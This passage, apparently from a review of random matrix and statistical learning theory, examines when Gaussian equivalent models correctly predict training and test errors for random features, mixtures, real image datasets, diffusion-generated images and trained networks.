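The first term is negative whenever |G| < 1, which happens 68 per cent of the time, while a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance is negative half the time. Suppose that the label is the sign of h₂(u·g), the prediction is the sign of the score, and the score has correlation 0.8 with h₂(u·g). The Gaussian model then predicts an error rate of 20.5 per cent, but the true rate is 24.0 per cent. The mean squared error in predicting h₂(u·g) itself is the same in both models, (1 − α)² + τ².

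### Which losses reveal the difference

Wen and colleagues tested this on random features with the ReLU activation, using 50 input dimensions, 1,250 samples and a ridge penalty of 0.001. The one-direction target was 1 + 2h₂(u·g) + h₃(u·g). The other target had the same constant and amounts of quadratic and cubic variation, but used random coefficients over all the quadratic and cubic polynomials. The Gaussian model gives the same prediction for both targets. They trained with the squared or hinge loss and measured test error with the squared loss or the 0–1 loss, which counts misclassified samples.

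| Training loss | Test loss | Gaussian prediction, random polynomial | Gaussian prediction, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| squared | squared | correct | correct |
| squared | 0–1 | correct | wrong |
| hinge | squared | correct | wrong |
| hinge | 0–1 | correct | wrong |

A better estimate of the covariance would not help in the last three rows, because the two targets have the same Gaussian model but different errors.

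They also plotted histograms of the scores for σ(t) = t², the squared loss, 2,500 samples and 1,250 hidden units. The scores were approximately Gaussian for the random polynomial and clearly not for the single direction.

This is consistent with Hu and Lu's theorem, which also allows labels that depend on one direction but concerns the proportional regime. Let ŵᵣ = wᵣ/√d, which has length about 1. The quadratic part of hidden unit r contains h₂(u·g) with coefficient ζ₂(ŵᵣ·u)². Let r₂ be the vector of the values (ŵᵣ·u)², with one entry per hidden unit. When the ŵᵣ are uniform on the unit sphere, the squared length of r₂ averages 3N/(d(d + 2)). This average is 0.045 with 600 hidden units and 200 input dimensions, and it tends to zero in the proportional regime. With 1,250 hidden units and 50 dimensions, it is 1.44. The contribution of the non-Gaussian direction therefore does not vanish in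 the quadratic regime, where there are also enough samples to learn that direction.

### The conditional Gaussian equivalent model

The remedy is to keep the direction that the label depends on and replace everything else. Let t = u·g be the component of the input that determines the label, and let r₁ be the vector with entries ŵᵣ·u. The conditional Gaussian equivalent model uses the features

ζ₀1 + ζ₁t r₁ + ζ₂h₂(t) r₂ + (Gaussian part),

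where the Gaussian part is independent of t and has the covariance of the remaining features. Given t, the features are Gaussian. Without conditioning, they are a high-dimensional Gaussian vector plus one non-Gaussian term along r₂. If the label depends on s directions, the model has s(s + 1)/2 such terms.

This also settles an ambiguity in the ordinary Gaussian model, whose prediction depends on which quantity one treats as the signal. Suppose the label is a function of h₂(u·g) in the proportional regime. Replacing h₂(u·g) by a Gaussian variable gives the wrong answer, because h₂(u·g) is not Gaussian. Treating u·g as the signal and h₂ as part of the labelling rule gives the right one. The conditional model rules out the first choice, because it requires the label to be a function of fixed-degree polynomials that are each nearly Gaussian. If none of these polynomials has degree one, as in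 the random polynomial example, there is nothing to condition on, and the conditional model is the same as the ordinary one.

Wen and colleagues proved that the random feature model and the conditional model have the same limiting training error under these assumptions:

- The inputs are Gaussian, the weight vectors are uniform on a sphere, and n and N both grow in proportion to d².
- The loss is convex, has three bounded derivatives and grows at least at a certain rate for wrong predictions.
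- The ridge penalty is no smaller than an inverse power of log d.
- The activation is a polynomial whose linear coefficient ζ₁ shrinks like d^(−c), for some c between 0 and 1/2.
- The label depends on a fixed number of directions and nearly Gaussian polynomials. For binary labels, some label noise is also necessary.

The theorem does not cover the ReLU activation or the hinge loss from their experiment, but the conditional model still matched the simulated errors there. The theorem also excludes the squared loss, because its derivative is unbounded, but they state that minor changes to the proof are enough to include it. The condition on ζ₁ is technical. The linear part of the activation gives the feature covariance d eigenvalues that grow with d, and shrinking ζ₁ makes these easier to control.

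The proof uses the Lindeberg exchange twice. The first exchange replaces the parts of the features of degree three and above, which behave like independent noise. The second replaces the quadratic part outside the directions that the label depends on. This requires that the trained weights not favour any of these other directions, meaning that the matrix Σᵣ aᵣŵᵣŵᵣᵀ restricted to them has only small eigenvalues. The proof verifies this by removing one direction at a time from the inputs and the weights and showing that the solution barely changes, uniformly over all directions.

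For the test errors to be equal, the training loss must also be sufficiently curved, the test loss must have three derivatives, and the training error of the conditional model must respond smoothly to a small added term, as in Hu and Lu's argument.

Because most of the conditional model is Gaussian, its errors can be calculated by solving for a few unknown numbers. One application is finding the smallest number of hidden units per sample at which some choice of output weights classifies the whole training set correctly. This threshold is 0.5 when each label is random and equally likely to be either class. When the labels depend on one direction, simulations with 50 dimensions and 1,125 samples, repeated 60 times per setting, showed a sharp transition where the conditional model predicts it. The ordinary Gaussian model predicted the wrong threshold.

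### Mixtures with non-Gaussian factors

The same failure occurs in the proportional regime when the data themselves are not Gaussian along the informative direction. The result of Dandi and colleagues for mixtures requires a Gaussian score within each class, a condition on the trained weights that one cannot read off the data distribution. Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, found a model in which one can. They train a linear classifier directly on samples of the form

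x = Σₖ (y sₖ + eₖ)vₖ,

where y = ±1 is the class, the vₖ are d fixed vectors, and the eₖ are independent symmetric noise variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A fixed number q of the factors have sₖ > 0 and carry information about the class. The rest are pure noise. The informative vectors are orthogonal to the noise vectors, and all the factors have bounded fourth moments.

For losses that are convex and smooth except at finitely many points, they proved that the score of a new sample behaves like

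ym + τẽ + ψ₁e₁ + … + ψ_q e_q,

where ẽ is an independent standard Gaussian variable. The many noise factors merge into the Gaussian term, whatever their distributions. The q informative factors keep theirs, because the trained weights align with them. The training and test performance match those of the Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances exactly when the noise e₁, …, e_q in the informative factors is Gaussian.

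In this model, one non-Gaussian factor among hundreds is enough to make the Gaussian prediction fail. The cause differs from the random scale of heavy-tailed elliptical data, because samples here have nearly equal lengths. If there is one informative factor, with s₁ = √2, the score in class +1 is ψ(√2 + e) + τẽ. The error rate then depends on τ/ψ, which measures how noisily the classifier has learned the informative direction.

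| τ/ψ | e is a random sign | e is uniform | e is Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| 0.25 | 2.4% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 17.4% | 16.7% | 15.9% |

With random signs, the factor is √2 ± 1 in one class and −√2 ± 1 in the other, so its sign identifies the class. A well-trained classifier does much better than the Gaussian mixture predicts, and a noisy one does slightly worse. The actual and predicted error rates can therefore agree by coincidence at an intermediate noise level.

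Whether training can exploit this depends on the loss. Mai and Liao proved that a classifier trained with the squared loss performs the same, on any given test set, as one trained on the equivalent Gaussian mixture. With any other loss in the class they studied, the two classifiers differ unless the informative noise is Gaussian. In a simulation with 200 dimensions and random-sign noise in the informative factor, the two classifiers gave indistinguishable scores on the same test samples when trained with the squared loss, but very different scores when trained with the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys)².

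Earlier work had shown that the squared loss is optimal for high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures. In a second simulation, with 800 samples and two informative factors, the logistic loss did no better than the squared loss on the Gaussian mixture. When one factor's noise was changed to random signs, the logistic loss was more accurate, even when the squared loss used its best ridge penalty. A practitioner who used the Gaussian model to choose a loss for this data would have chosen the less accurate one.

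### The score as a projection plus Gaussian noise

The scores in both examples are a non-Gaussian term plus independent Gaussian noise. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, propose that this holds in general. Training on a random dataset gives random weights, which one can split into their average ā over datasets and a fluctuation around it. The score of a new sample x is then approximately

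ā·x + τz,

where z is standard Gaussian and independent of x and its label. The fluctuation spreads over all the directions, with a variance of order 1/n in each, so its contribution is Gaussian. The average ā is a fixed vector and can point along a direction in which the data are not Gaussian. So the score is Gaussian in the limit exactly when the projection ā·x is.

The formulas for ā and τ rest on an unproven extension of the convex Gaussian min–max theorem, which applies to training problems with a Gaussian data matrix. The theorem replaces the matrix with two random vectors, one with an entry per sample and one with an entry per input dimension, and the simpler problem has the same limit. Yaakoubi and colleagues conjecture that the theorem still holds for independent samples with a suitable concentration property if a fresh data sample replaces the second vector. The formula for the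 score also assumes that the trained weights are asymptotically Gaussian along every fixed direction. They support this assumption only with a heuristic argument that the weights are roughly an average over many weakly dependent samples.

Two checks support the conjecture. For linear factor mixtures, the resulting equations reduce to those that Mai and Liao proved by a different method, and for ridge regression they agree with the usual resolvent calculation.

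Yaakoubi and colleagues vary the loss from squared to absolute error, using (1 − w)(s − y)² + w|s − y| with w between 0 and 1, where s is the score and y is the label. The labels are a linear function of 30 independent features plus noise, each feature has a distribution with two peaks, and there are 50 training samples. At w = 0, Gaussian features with the same mean and covariance gave the right test error, although the score was clearly non-Gaussian. For w > 0, the Gaussian features gave the wrong error, while the new formula followed the simulations. The absolute loss has a kink, so the loss does not satisfy their smoothness assumptions when w > 0.

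With independent features, a projection ā·x is far from Gaussian only if ā puts much of its weight on a few coordinates or if there are few coordinates in total, by the same argument as for a neuron's input. This experiment has only thirty features, so it illustrates the mechanism better than it shows the size of the effect in high dimensions.

They also show where the non-Gaussian part can come from. Suppose each sample is the sum of a structured part and independent Gaussian noise, where the structured part lies in a fixed subspace and carries all the information about the label. For ridge penalties and noise of equal variance in every direction, ā lies in that subspace. With unequal variances, ā can lie outside it, but the structured part is still the only source of non-Gaussian scores.

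### Why squared losses keep the error universal

For fixed weights a and features v, the mean squared test error of the score s = a·v/√N is

E[y²] − (2/√N) a·E[yv] + (1/N) aᵀE[vvᵀ]a.

The expected squared loss depends only on the second moments of the labels and features, whatever the score's distribution. The expected 0–1 loss depends on how often the score has the wrong sign, which the second moments do not determine.

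The same holds for training. The trained weights balance the penalty against the average over the samples of ℓ′(s; y)v, where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss. With the left-out score s₀ and the quadratic form γ from Hu and Lu's argument, the slope of the squared loss after training is

s − y = (s₀ − y)/(1 + γ),

and γ is nearly the same for every sample. The slope is linear in s₀ and y, so its average product with v again depends only on second moments. So does its mean square, which sets the size of the random fluctuations in the weights. For the logistic or hinge loss, the slope is a nonlinear function of s₀, and the averages depend on the whole distribution of the score.

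The Gaussian model therefore predicts the right error only if the training and test losses are both squared. With a squared training loss and a 0–1 test loss, it gives the weights the right limiting mean and covariance but incorrectly predicts how often their scores have the wrong sign. With a hinge training loss, the weights themselves are different under the Gaussian model.

Yaakoubi and colleagues derive an explicit formula for the ridge test error with linear labels. It depends only on the mean and covariance of the data, the true coefficients, the noise variance and the penalty. The exception still requires γ, which grows with a sample's length, to be nearly equal across samples. Elliptical data violate this requirement, so their ridge error differs from the Gaussian one even though both use squared loss.

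### Replacing a mixture by a single Gaussian

A mixture of several clusters is not Gaussian along the line between two cluster means, so whether one Gaussian can replace it depends on whether the trained weights have a component along that line. In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Luca Pesce and colleagues use the replica method to work this out for labels that depend on β·x rather than on the cluster, where β is a fixed vector of target weights.

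The cluster means drop out of the training and test errors if the following conditions hold:

- β is uncorrelated with the means, and remains so after a weighting by the cluster covariances. A randomly chosen β satisfies this.
- Flipping the signs of the score and the label together leaves the loss and the labelling rule unchanged.
- The penalty is a ridge penalty.

The trained weights then have almost no component along the few directions that separate the clusters. If the clusters also share a covariance matrix, the errors are the same as for a single Gaussian with that covariance. In the limit of zero penalty, the errors no longer depend on the covariance either, provided that the minimiser is unique. Noisy labels therefore stop being linearly separable at the same number of samples per dimension for such a mixture as for a Gaussian with independent coordinates.

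When β is correlated with the means, the errors change. Pesce and colleagues give an exact formula for ridge regression on two equally likely clusters centred at m and −m, with variance 1 in every direction around each centre. If m and β have length 1 and the labels are noiseless, the error of a single Gaussian with the same covariance as the clusters has to be multiplied by

1 − (m·β)²(η² + 2η − 1)/(1 + η)²,

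where η is the fraction of a true coefficient that ridge regression recovers on average in a direction of variance 1. At η = 0.5 and full alignment, the error is 11 per cent lower than the single Gaussian predicts. At η = 0.2, it is 39 per cent higher. The correction grows with the square of m·β, so a correlation of 0.1 changes the error by only about 0.1 per cent at η = 0.5. Any correlation breaks exact equality, but a weak one hardly matters.

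This correction arises because the clusters have covariance I, but the data as a whole have covariance I + mmᵀ, since the means add variance along m. Ridge regression on a single Gaussian with covariance I + mmᵀ gives the same factor, as the argument for squared losses implies. For the logistic loss, matching the overall covariance is not enough in general, because m·x has two components centred at 1 and −1. In simulations with 500 dimensions and 600 samples, the training errors of both ridge and logistic regression moved away from the prediction for the clusters' own covariance as β became more aligned with m.

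Without a penalty, and with more samples than dimensions, the correction for ridge regression disappears for every β. Ordinary least squares is unbiased, so its error comes only from the label noise and does not depend on the direction of β. Fitting d coefficients to n samples removes d of the n dimensions of the noise, which leaves a mean squared training error of Δ(1 − d/n) for noise of variance Δ. This formula requires only linear labels and a data matrix of full rank, so it holds for any mixture.

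The test error is not universal in the same way when the clusters have different covariances. The elliptical data with a two-valued scale are a mixture of two such clusters, one with variance 0.2 in every direction and the other with variance 1.8. Their ridge test error was higher than the Gaussian one, even though β was random and both clusters had mean zero.

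## How well do the predictions fit real datasets and trained networks?

A Gaussian model of a real dataset needs only the mean and covariance of the samples, or of each class. The errors it predicts often agree closely with those of models trained on the data itself for regression with the squared loss, and for images generated by a neural network. They agree less reliably for classifiers trained on photographs. The theory of random weights also stops describing a network once training has moved the hidden weights far enough from their initial values.

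### Learning curves from covariances

In 2021 Bruno Loureiro and colleagues derived a formula for the errors of a model with fixed features, assuming that the features and the quantities that determine the label are jointly Gaussian. The formula needs only the covariances within and between these two groups of variables. They estimated the covariances from MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and from Fashion-MNIST. The predicted learning curves (test error against number of training samples) matched those of kernel ridge regression on the images.

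Ridge regression is an easy test because, with squared loss, the error depends almost entirely on second moments. Classification with logistic loss is a harder test. *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (Ghane, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reviews the comparisons by Loureiro's group and Pesce's group.

| Data | Features and labels | Training | Gaussian prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | pixels, or the feature map of a two-layer network | logistic regression | close, with one Gaussian per class |
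| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | random features, labels from a random teacher | ridge and logistic regression | close, including the double descent peak |
| images from a generative adversarial network | labels from a three-layer network | logistic regression | close |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | the comparison for the generated images | logistic regression | wrong |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | no preprocessing | linear models with a random teacher | wrong |

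In the last case, the mismatch arose only when Pesce and colleagues did not preprocess the data with a random feature map, a wavelet transform or an orthogonal projection. Random features probably help because each one sums over thousands of pixels, and such sums tend to be closer to Gaussian than the pixels are.

### Predictions from the raw data

Loureiro's formula needs the covariance of the nonlinear features, so one has to compute the features on the dataset first. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull et al., 2025) starts from the covariance of the pixels instead. It studies kernels that depend on two samples only through their lengths and inner product, as the expected kernel Φ does when the weights are Gaussian. For samples of equal length, such a kernel is a power series in the inner product, Σ c_ℓ (x·x′)^ℓ/ℓ!.

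An eigenfunction of the kernel is a function that comes back multiplied by a number, its eigenvalue, when one averages it against the kernel over the data. Let γ₁, γ₂, … be the variances of the data along the principal components, and let z₁, z₂, … be the coordinates along them, scaled to variance 1. Karkada and colleagues approximate the eigenfunctions by products of Hermite polynomials, h_p(z₁)h_q(z₂)⋯, with eigenvalues

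c_ℓ γ₁^p γ₂^q ⋯, where ℓ = p + q + ⋯ is the total degree.

The approximation provably becomes exact for Gaussian data in two limits, when the width of a Gaussian kernel goes to infinity and when a kernel's coefficients c_ℓ fall off ever faster. For images it remains an approximation and has to be tested.

Several groups had already derived a formula that turns the eigenvalues into a test error. Write θⱼ for the eigenvalues, vⱼ for the coefficients of the target function on the eigenfunctions, λ for the ridge penalty and Δ for the variance of the label noise. First solve

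Σⱼ θⱼ/(θⱼ + κ) + λ/κ = n

for κ. The test error, including the noise in the test labels, is then approximately

[n / (n − Σⱼ (θⱼ/(θⱼ + κ))²)] × [Σⱼ (κ/(θⱼ + κ))² vⱼ² + Δ].

The model learns eigenfunctions with θⱼ far above κ and fails to learn those with θⱼ far below it. For a linear kernel with 1,000 equal eigenvalues, 500 samples, almost no penalty and a target of variance 1, every ratio θⱼ/(θⱼ + κ) is 1/2, the first bracket is 2, and the error is 2(0.25 + Δ) = 0.5 + 2Δ.

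With a wide kernel, the model learns all the linear functions first if the samples have equal variance in all directions, but it can learn some quadratic functions before some linear ones if the variances are unequal. For example, c₂/c₁ is 1/16 for a Gaussian kernel of width 4. If the leading component has variance 0.5, the eigenvalue of h₂(z₁) exceeds that of a linear function along any component with variance below 0.5²/16 ≈ 0.016, so the model learns h₂(z₁) before those linear functions.

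Image data have very unequal variances along different principal directions. Karkada and colleagues measure this by the effective dimension, (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², where the γᵢ are the eigenvalues of the data covariance. For centred samples of length 1, the typical size of an inner product is one over the square root of the effective dimension.

| Dataset | Processing | Kernel | Effective dimension | Typical inner product |
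|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | none | Gaussian | about 9 | 0.33 |
| SVHN | partly whitened, scaled to length 1 | Laplace | about 21 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet-32 | partly whitened, scaled to length 1 | neural tangent kernel, ReLU | about 40 | 0.16 |

The predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions closely matched the measured ones on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet-32, although none of these datasets is nearly orthogonal. CIFAR-5m contains more than five million images produced by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN contains over 600,000 photographs of digits on house numbers, and ImageNet-32 contains photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

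The predicted learning curves also matched the measured ones. The tasks included distinguishing vehicles from animals in CIFAR-5m and even from odd digits in SVHN, with up to 50 trials, each using a fresh test set of 5,000 samples. A prediction that assumed Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction was clearly wrong, so most of the success comes from using the actual covariance.

But predictions for real labels require more than the covariance. Karkada and colleagues estimated the coefficients vⱼ from 80,000 labelled images, using 30,000 polynomials. If the data were Gaussian, the polynomials would be uncorrelated, and one could estimate each coefficient separately. But the polynomials are correlated on real images, so this method counted some of the signal more than once, and the predicted curves were often far off. They fixed this by making the polynomials orthogonal on the images,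 which brings higher moments of the data back into the calculation. For the Laplace kernel, predictions for real labels also failed unless the samples had equal length.

The error formula also assumes that the eigenfunctions behave like independent Gaussian variables. This is false, since h₂(z₁) is a function of z₁. The formula still works well in practice, presumably because the regression uses squared losses.

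### When are data Gaussian enough?

Karkada and colleagues tested where the approximation fails. On Gaussian data whose leading component had variance 0.83, it broke down once the width of a Gaussian kernel fell to about 1, because higher-degree terms no longer had smaller eigenvalues than lower-degree ones. The approximation worked at low effective dimension for the Gaussian kernel, which is smooth, but needed an effective dimension of about 20 or more for the Laplace kernel, which has a cusp where the two samples coincide.

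Karkada and colleagues plotted histograms of the first four principal coordinates of CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and a UCI table of mushroom characteristics. The histograms were fairly close to Gaussian for CIFAR-10, less so for SVHN, less again for MNIST, and not at all for the mushrooms. With 8,000 samples from each dataset and a Gaussian kernel of width 3, the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions became less accurate in the same order. Even for the mushrooms, the predictions showed roughly the right trend, but the values were wrong. The results are evidence of a pattern, but they don't provide a criterion for judging other datasets, because the four datasets differ in other ways too and the paper does not define "Gaussian enough" precisely.

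The order looks inconsistent with the earlier table, where MNIST matched the Gaussian model and CIFAR-10 did not, because the two tests use the Gaussian assumption differently. Karkada and colleagues need Gaussian inputs to compute the eigenfunctions of a nonlinear kernel. A linear classifier only requires the right distribution for the score. That distribution depends on the trained weights, and histograms of the leading components do not determine it.

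### Random labels

Predictions are much easier to match to real data when the labels are unrelated to the images. In *Gaussian universality of perceptrons with random labels*, Federica Gerace and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained on random labels has the same minimum training loss on a mixture of Gaussian clusters with a common covariance as on a single Gaussian with that covariance. As the penalty goes to zero, the loss no longer depends on the covariance either. They found the same behaviour in experiments on a range of real datasets. Training loss is the relevant measure because no classifier can predict random labels on new samples better than chance.

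A symmetry argument shows why random labels make scores closer to Gaussian. Suppose that each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, that the loss is unchanged when the score and the label both change sign, and that the penalty is a ridge penalty. Flipping every training label then changes the trained weights from a to −a. The original and flipped labels are equally likely, so the average ā of the trained weights is zero for any fixed set of images. In the decomposition of Yaakoubi and colleagues, only the term ā·x can make a score non-Gaussian, so only the Gaussian noise is left. The argument holds only if the noise has nearly the same variance for every sample, which is not true of elliptical data with a random scale.

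Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that the number of ways a plane through the origin can split n points in d dimensions does not depend on where the points are, as long as any d of them are linearly independent. The probability that a linear classifier can fit n random labels is therefore exactly the same for photographs as for Gaussian noise. With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, this probability is about 96 per cent for 1,500 samples, exactly 50 per cent for 1,568 and about 2 per cent for 1,650. For real images, d is the dimension of the space they span, which is smaller than the number of pixels if some pixels are always blank.

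Agreement on random labels is therefore weak evidence of agreement on real ones. Real labels are related to the images, so ā points along directions that distinguish the classes, and the images are least likely to be Gaussian along those directions.

### Two digits in each class

Yaakoubi and colleagues merged the digits 3 and 6 of MNIST into one class and 4 and 7 into the other, trained a linear classifier on the pixels, and compared it with one trained on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. The histogram of the scores was clearly non-Gaussian, and test performance on the Gaussian data differed substantially from that on the digits. They plot this gap but do not give its size. Their formula matched both the histogram and the performance, but it averages over the distribution of the images, so it uses far more information than a covariance matrix.

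When a class merges several digits, its scores are unlikely to follow a Gaussian distribution, because the class consists of at least two clusters. Suppose a class contains two equally common digits whose scores average 1 and 3, each with standard deviation 0.5, and a negative score is an error. About 2.3 per cent of the first digit's scores are negative and almost none of the second's, so the error rate for the class is 1.1 per cent. A single Gaussian with the same mean (2) and standard deviation (1.12) as the whole class predicts 3.7 per cent.

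This may explain why Loureiro's group found a close match for logistic regression on MNIST while Yaakoubi and colleagues did not. The match depends on how the classes are composed and which directions the classifier uses, so the dataset alone does not determine whether the Gaussian predictions hold.

### Generated images

Images from a generative adversarial network are Lipschitz functions of Gaussian noise, so they concentrate, provided that the Lipschitz constant does not grow with the dimension. In 2020 Mohamed Seddik and colleagues used this argument to show that the Gram matrix of a pre-trained classifier's internal representations of such images has the same limiting eigenvalues as for a Gaussian mixture. Goldt and colleagues tested their predictions for logistic regression on random features using images generated by a network trained on CIFAR-100.

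Ghane and colleagues extend the argument to diffusion models, which start from Gaussian noise and remove it over many steps. The Lipschitz constants of the steps multiply, so forty steps with a constant of 1.1 each could stretch distances by a factor of 45. They prove concentration assuming that no step stretches distances, except with a probability exponentially small in the dimension.

Their evidence for this condition is that the length of the image vector fell at every step in 10,240 runs. This is weaker than what the theorem needs, because a map can shrink every vector and still move some points further apart. In the plane, for example, a map that halves the length of every vector and multiplies its angle by six triples the distance between neighbouring points on a circle. They also observed that images from two independent noise vectors end up much closer together than the noise vectors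 were. This shows that distances shrink on average, but not that they shrink everywhere.

Ghane and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels (12,288 coordinates per image) to generate 10,240 images for each of 20 classes, and fitted one Gaussian per class. They then trained linear classifiers on the images and on samples from the Gaussian mixture, with 128 to 4,096 training samples per class and 10 to 20 runs at each size. The two sets of classifiers had matching test accuracies across these sizes and for several subsets of the classes. Most runs used the squared error after applying a softmax or sigmoid function to the scores. The accuracies also matched in a smaller set of runs with the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification.

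Existing theorems do not explain this match. They require the variance to be spread fairly evenly over all directions, but in the generated images the i-th largest eigenvalue of each class covariance falls off roughly as a power of i, with an exponent between −1 and −7/5. Ghane and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian vector whose variances are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. In high dimensions its squared length averages 1.64, with a variance of about 2.16 that does not shrink as the dimension grows. Its effective dimension is only 2.5. The vector still concentrates in the sense that its tails are light, but averages over its coordinates do not converge to fixed values.

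Noam Levi and Yaron Oz found in 2023 that the eigenvalues of real image datasets closely match those of Gaussian data whose population eigenvalues follow a power law. But the concentration argument applies only to images that a suitable generator produces from noise, and nobody has shown that photographs have this form. In Loureiro's comparison, the Gaussian model predicted the errors on generated images but failed on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Because CIFAR-5m consists of generated images, the agreement that Karkada and colleagues found on it is weaker evidence about photographs than their results on SVHN and ImageNet-32.

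### Spectra after training

All the theorems about K assume random weights independent of the data. Fan and Wang studied how training all of a network's layers changes K. They drew 1,000 samples uniformly from a sphere in 800 dimensions and set each label to σ(v·x) for a fixed vector v. They then trained a network with three hidden layers of 800 neurons for 300 passes through the data. The mean squared training error fell to 10⁻⁴, and the network explained 81 per cent of the variance in the labels of new samples.

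The bulk of K became wider than the theory predicts for random weights, and two large outliers appeared. The two corresponding eigenvectors accounted for 96 per cent of the variance of the training labels, whereas two directions chosen without regard to the labels would account for about 0.2 per cent.

In a second experiment, Fan and Wang used 10,000 photographs of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10. They removed the five leading principal components, so that the leading eigenvectors of K would not predict the labels before training, and trained a network with four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. Its test accuracy was 85.3 per cent, compared with 90.7 per cent when they kept the components. Before training, a classifier that used only the two leading components of the last layer's features reached 51.4 per cent accuracy on the training set, which is close to guessing. After training, such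 a classifier reached 96.8 per cent.

The limiting distribution for random weights matched the bulk of this network before training, so training caused the change. The evidence comes from two small networks, each trained with a single setup, but theory predicts this kind of change after even one step of gradient descent.

### One step of gradient descent

Take the two-layer network with Gaussian samples and the squared loss, and start from small output weights, so that the first predictions are close to zero. One gradient step changes the weights of neuron r by an amount proportional to

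aᵣ Σᵢ yᵢ σ′(wᵣ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

Replacing the slope σ′ by its average b leaves b·aᵣ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Every neuron therefore moves along the same direction, the sum of the samples weighted by their labels, and the change to W is approximately a matrix of rank one. Let u be the unit vector in this direction, αᵣ the output weight of neuron r rescaled to variance 1, and t = √d u·x, which is close to a standard Gaussian variable for a new sample. The input to neuron r becomes

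wᵣ·x + cαᵣt,

where c grows with the learning rate. Averaging over the random part wᵣ·x gives the part of the output that depends on t:

Σₖ ζₖ(cαᵣt)ᵏ/√(k!).

The features now contain t, t², t³ and so on, with coefficients that follow a pattern shared by all the neurons. The k-th power adds a term of size about nc²ᵏ to K, whose bulk eigenvalues are of order 1. The k-th power therefore produces an outlier once c is well above n^(−1/(2k)), if ζₖ is not zero. Ignoring constants, the thresholds for c with 10,000 samples are 0.01 for the linear term, 0.1 for the quadratic and 0.22 for the cubic.

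In 2022 Jimmy Ba and colleagues analysed this step for labels that depend on one direction, with n, d and N growing in proportion. When c is of order 1/√N, the Gaussian equivalent model still holds for the updated features, and ridge regression on them improves on the initial random features but cannot outperform the best linear function of the input. When c is of order 1, ridge regression on the updated features can outperform a wide range of random feature models and kernels for certain labels. In 2023 Behrad Moniri and colleagues proved that for learning rates between these two scales, outliers appear one polynomial degree at a time, and that these outliers determine the limiting training and test errors.

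For a new Gaussian sample, the inputs to the hidden units remain jointly Gaussian even after a large step, but the linear equivalent fails because the inputs to different neurons are no longer nearly uncorrelated. With c = 1, two neurons with αᵣ = 1 have inputs with correlation 1/2, and the quadratic parts of their outputs have correlation 1/4. A further layer, or the output weights, can use the information in that shared quadratic part, which independent noise would not contain.

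Maria Refinetti and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent learn higher moments of the data as training continues, so their test error eventually differs from the error on Gaussian data with the same covariance. Some of the structure of the Gaussian theory still carries over. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks on one Hermite polynomial at a time, using CIFAR-5m images or Gaussian data as inputs and learning rates large enough to change the features. The time to reach an error of 0.1 scaled as one over the square root of the eigenvalue calculated for kernel regression. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took about ten times as long to learn, whereas gradient descent with a fixed kernel would take 100 times as long.

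### How Gaussian are trained weights?

Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, trained 1,000 copies of a small network on MNIST from Gaussian starting weights and another 1,000 from uniform ones. Each network had three hidden layers of ten neurons. Average accuracy was 89 per cent with the Gaussian start and 90 per cent with the uniform one. They treated each 10 × 10 weight matrix as one draw from an unknown distribution and asked which Gaussian distribution describes the 1,000 draws.

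A general Gaussian distribution over 100 weights has 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances. Hirst and Ramgoolam assume that relabelling the rows and columns of the weight matrix in the same way leaves the distribution unchanged, which reduces the number of parameters to 13. They fitted these parameters to averages such as the sum of the diagonal entries and the sum of all the squares. They then used the fitted model to predict 39 averages of third and fourth order, which a Gaussian's means and covariances determine.

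Independent Gaussian weights were a good description of the matrices before training but a poor one afterwards. The 13-parameter model fitted well throughout training, in every layer studied and for both kinds of starting weights. It also fitted networks trained with a penalty on the weights. So the trained weights in these networks were approximately Gaussian, but correlated.

Even if the entries of a trained W look Gaussian, the theorems still don't apply, because the derivation of the resolvent requires different neurons to have independent weights. The one-step calculation shows how little a test for Gaussian entries can reveal. After a step with c = 0.3, each entry of W is a Gaussian variable plus 0.3 times the product of two roughly independent Gaussian variables. Scaled to variance 1, its fourth moment is 3.04 instead of 3, but with 10,000 samples the same step is large enough to produce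 outliers in K up to the cubic term.

Earlier work that Hirst and Ramgoolam cite often found heavy-tailed eigenvalue distributions in the weight matrices of larger trained networks. Gaussian weights with strongly unequal covariances also produce heavy-tailed eigenvalues, so the entries need not be heavy-tailed and the theorems on heavy-tailed weights may not apply. Ten neurons per layer is also far from the limit that random matrix theory describes, and when Hirst and Ramgoolam made the layers wider, they found specific departures from the Gaussian model.
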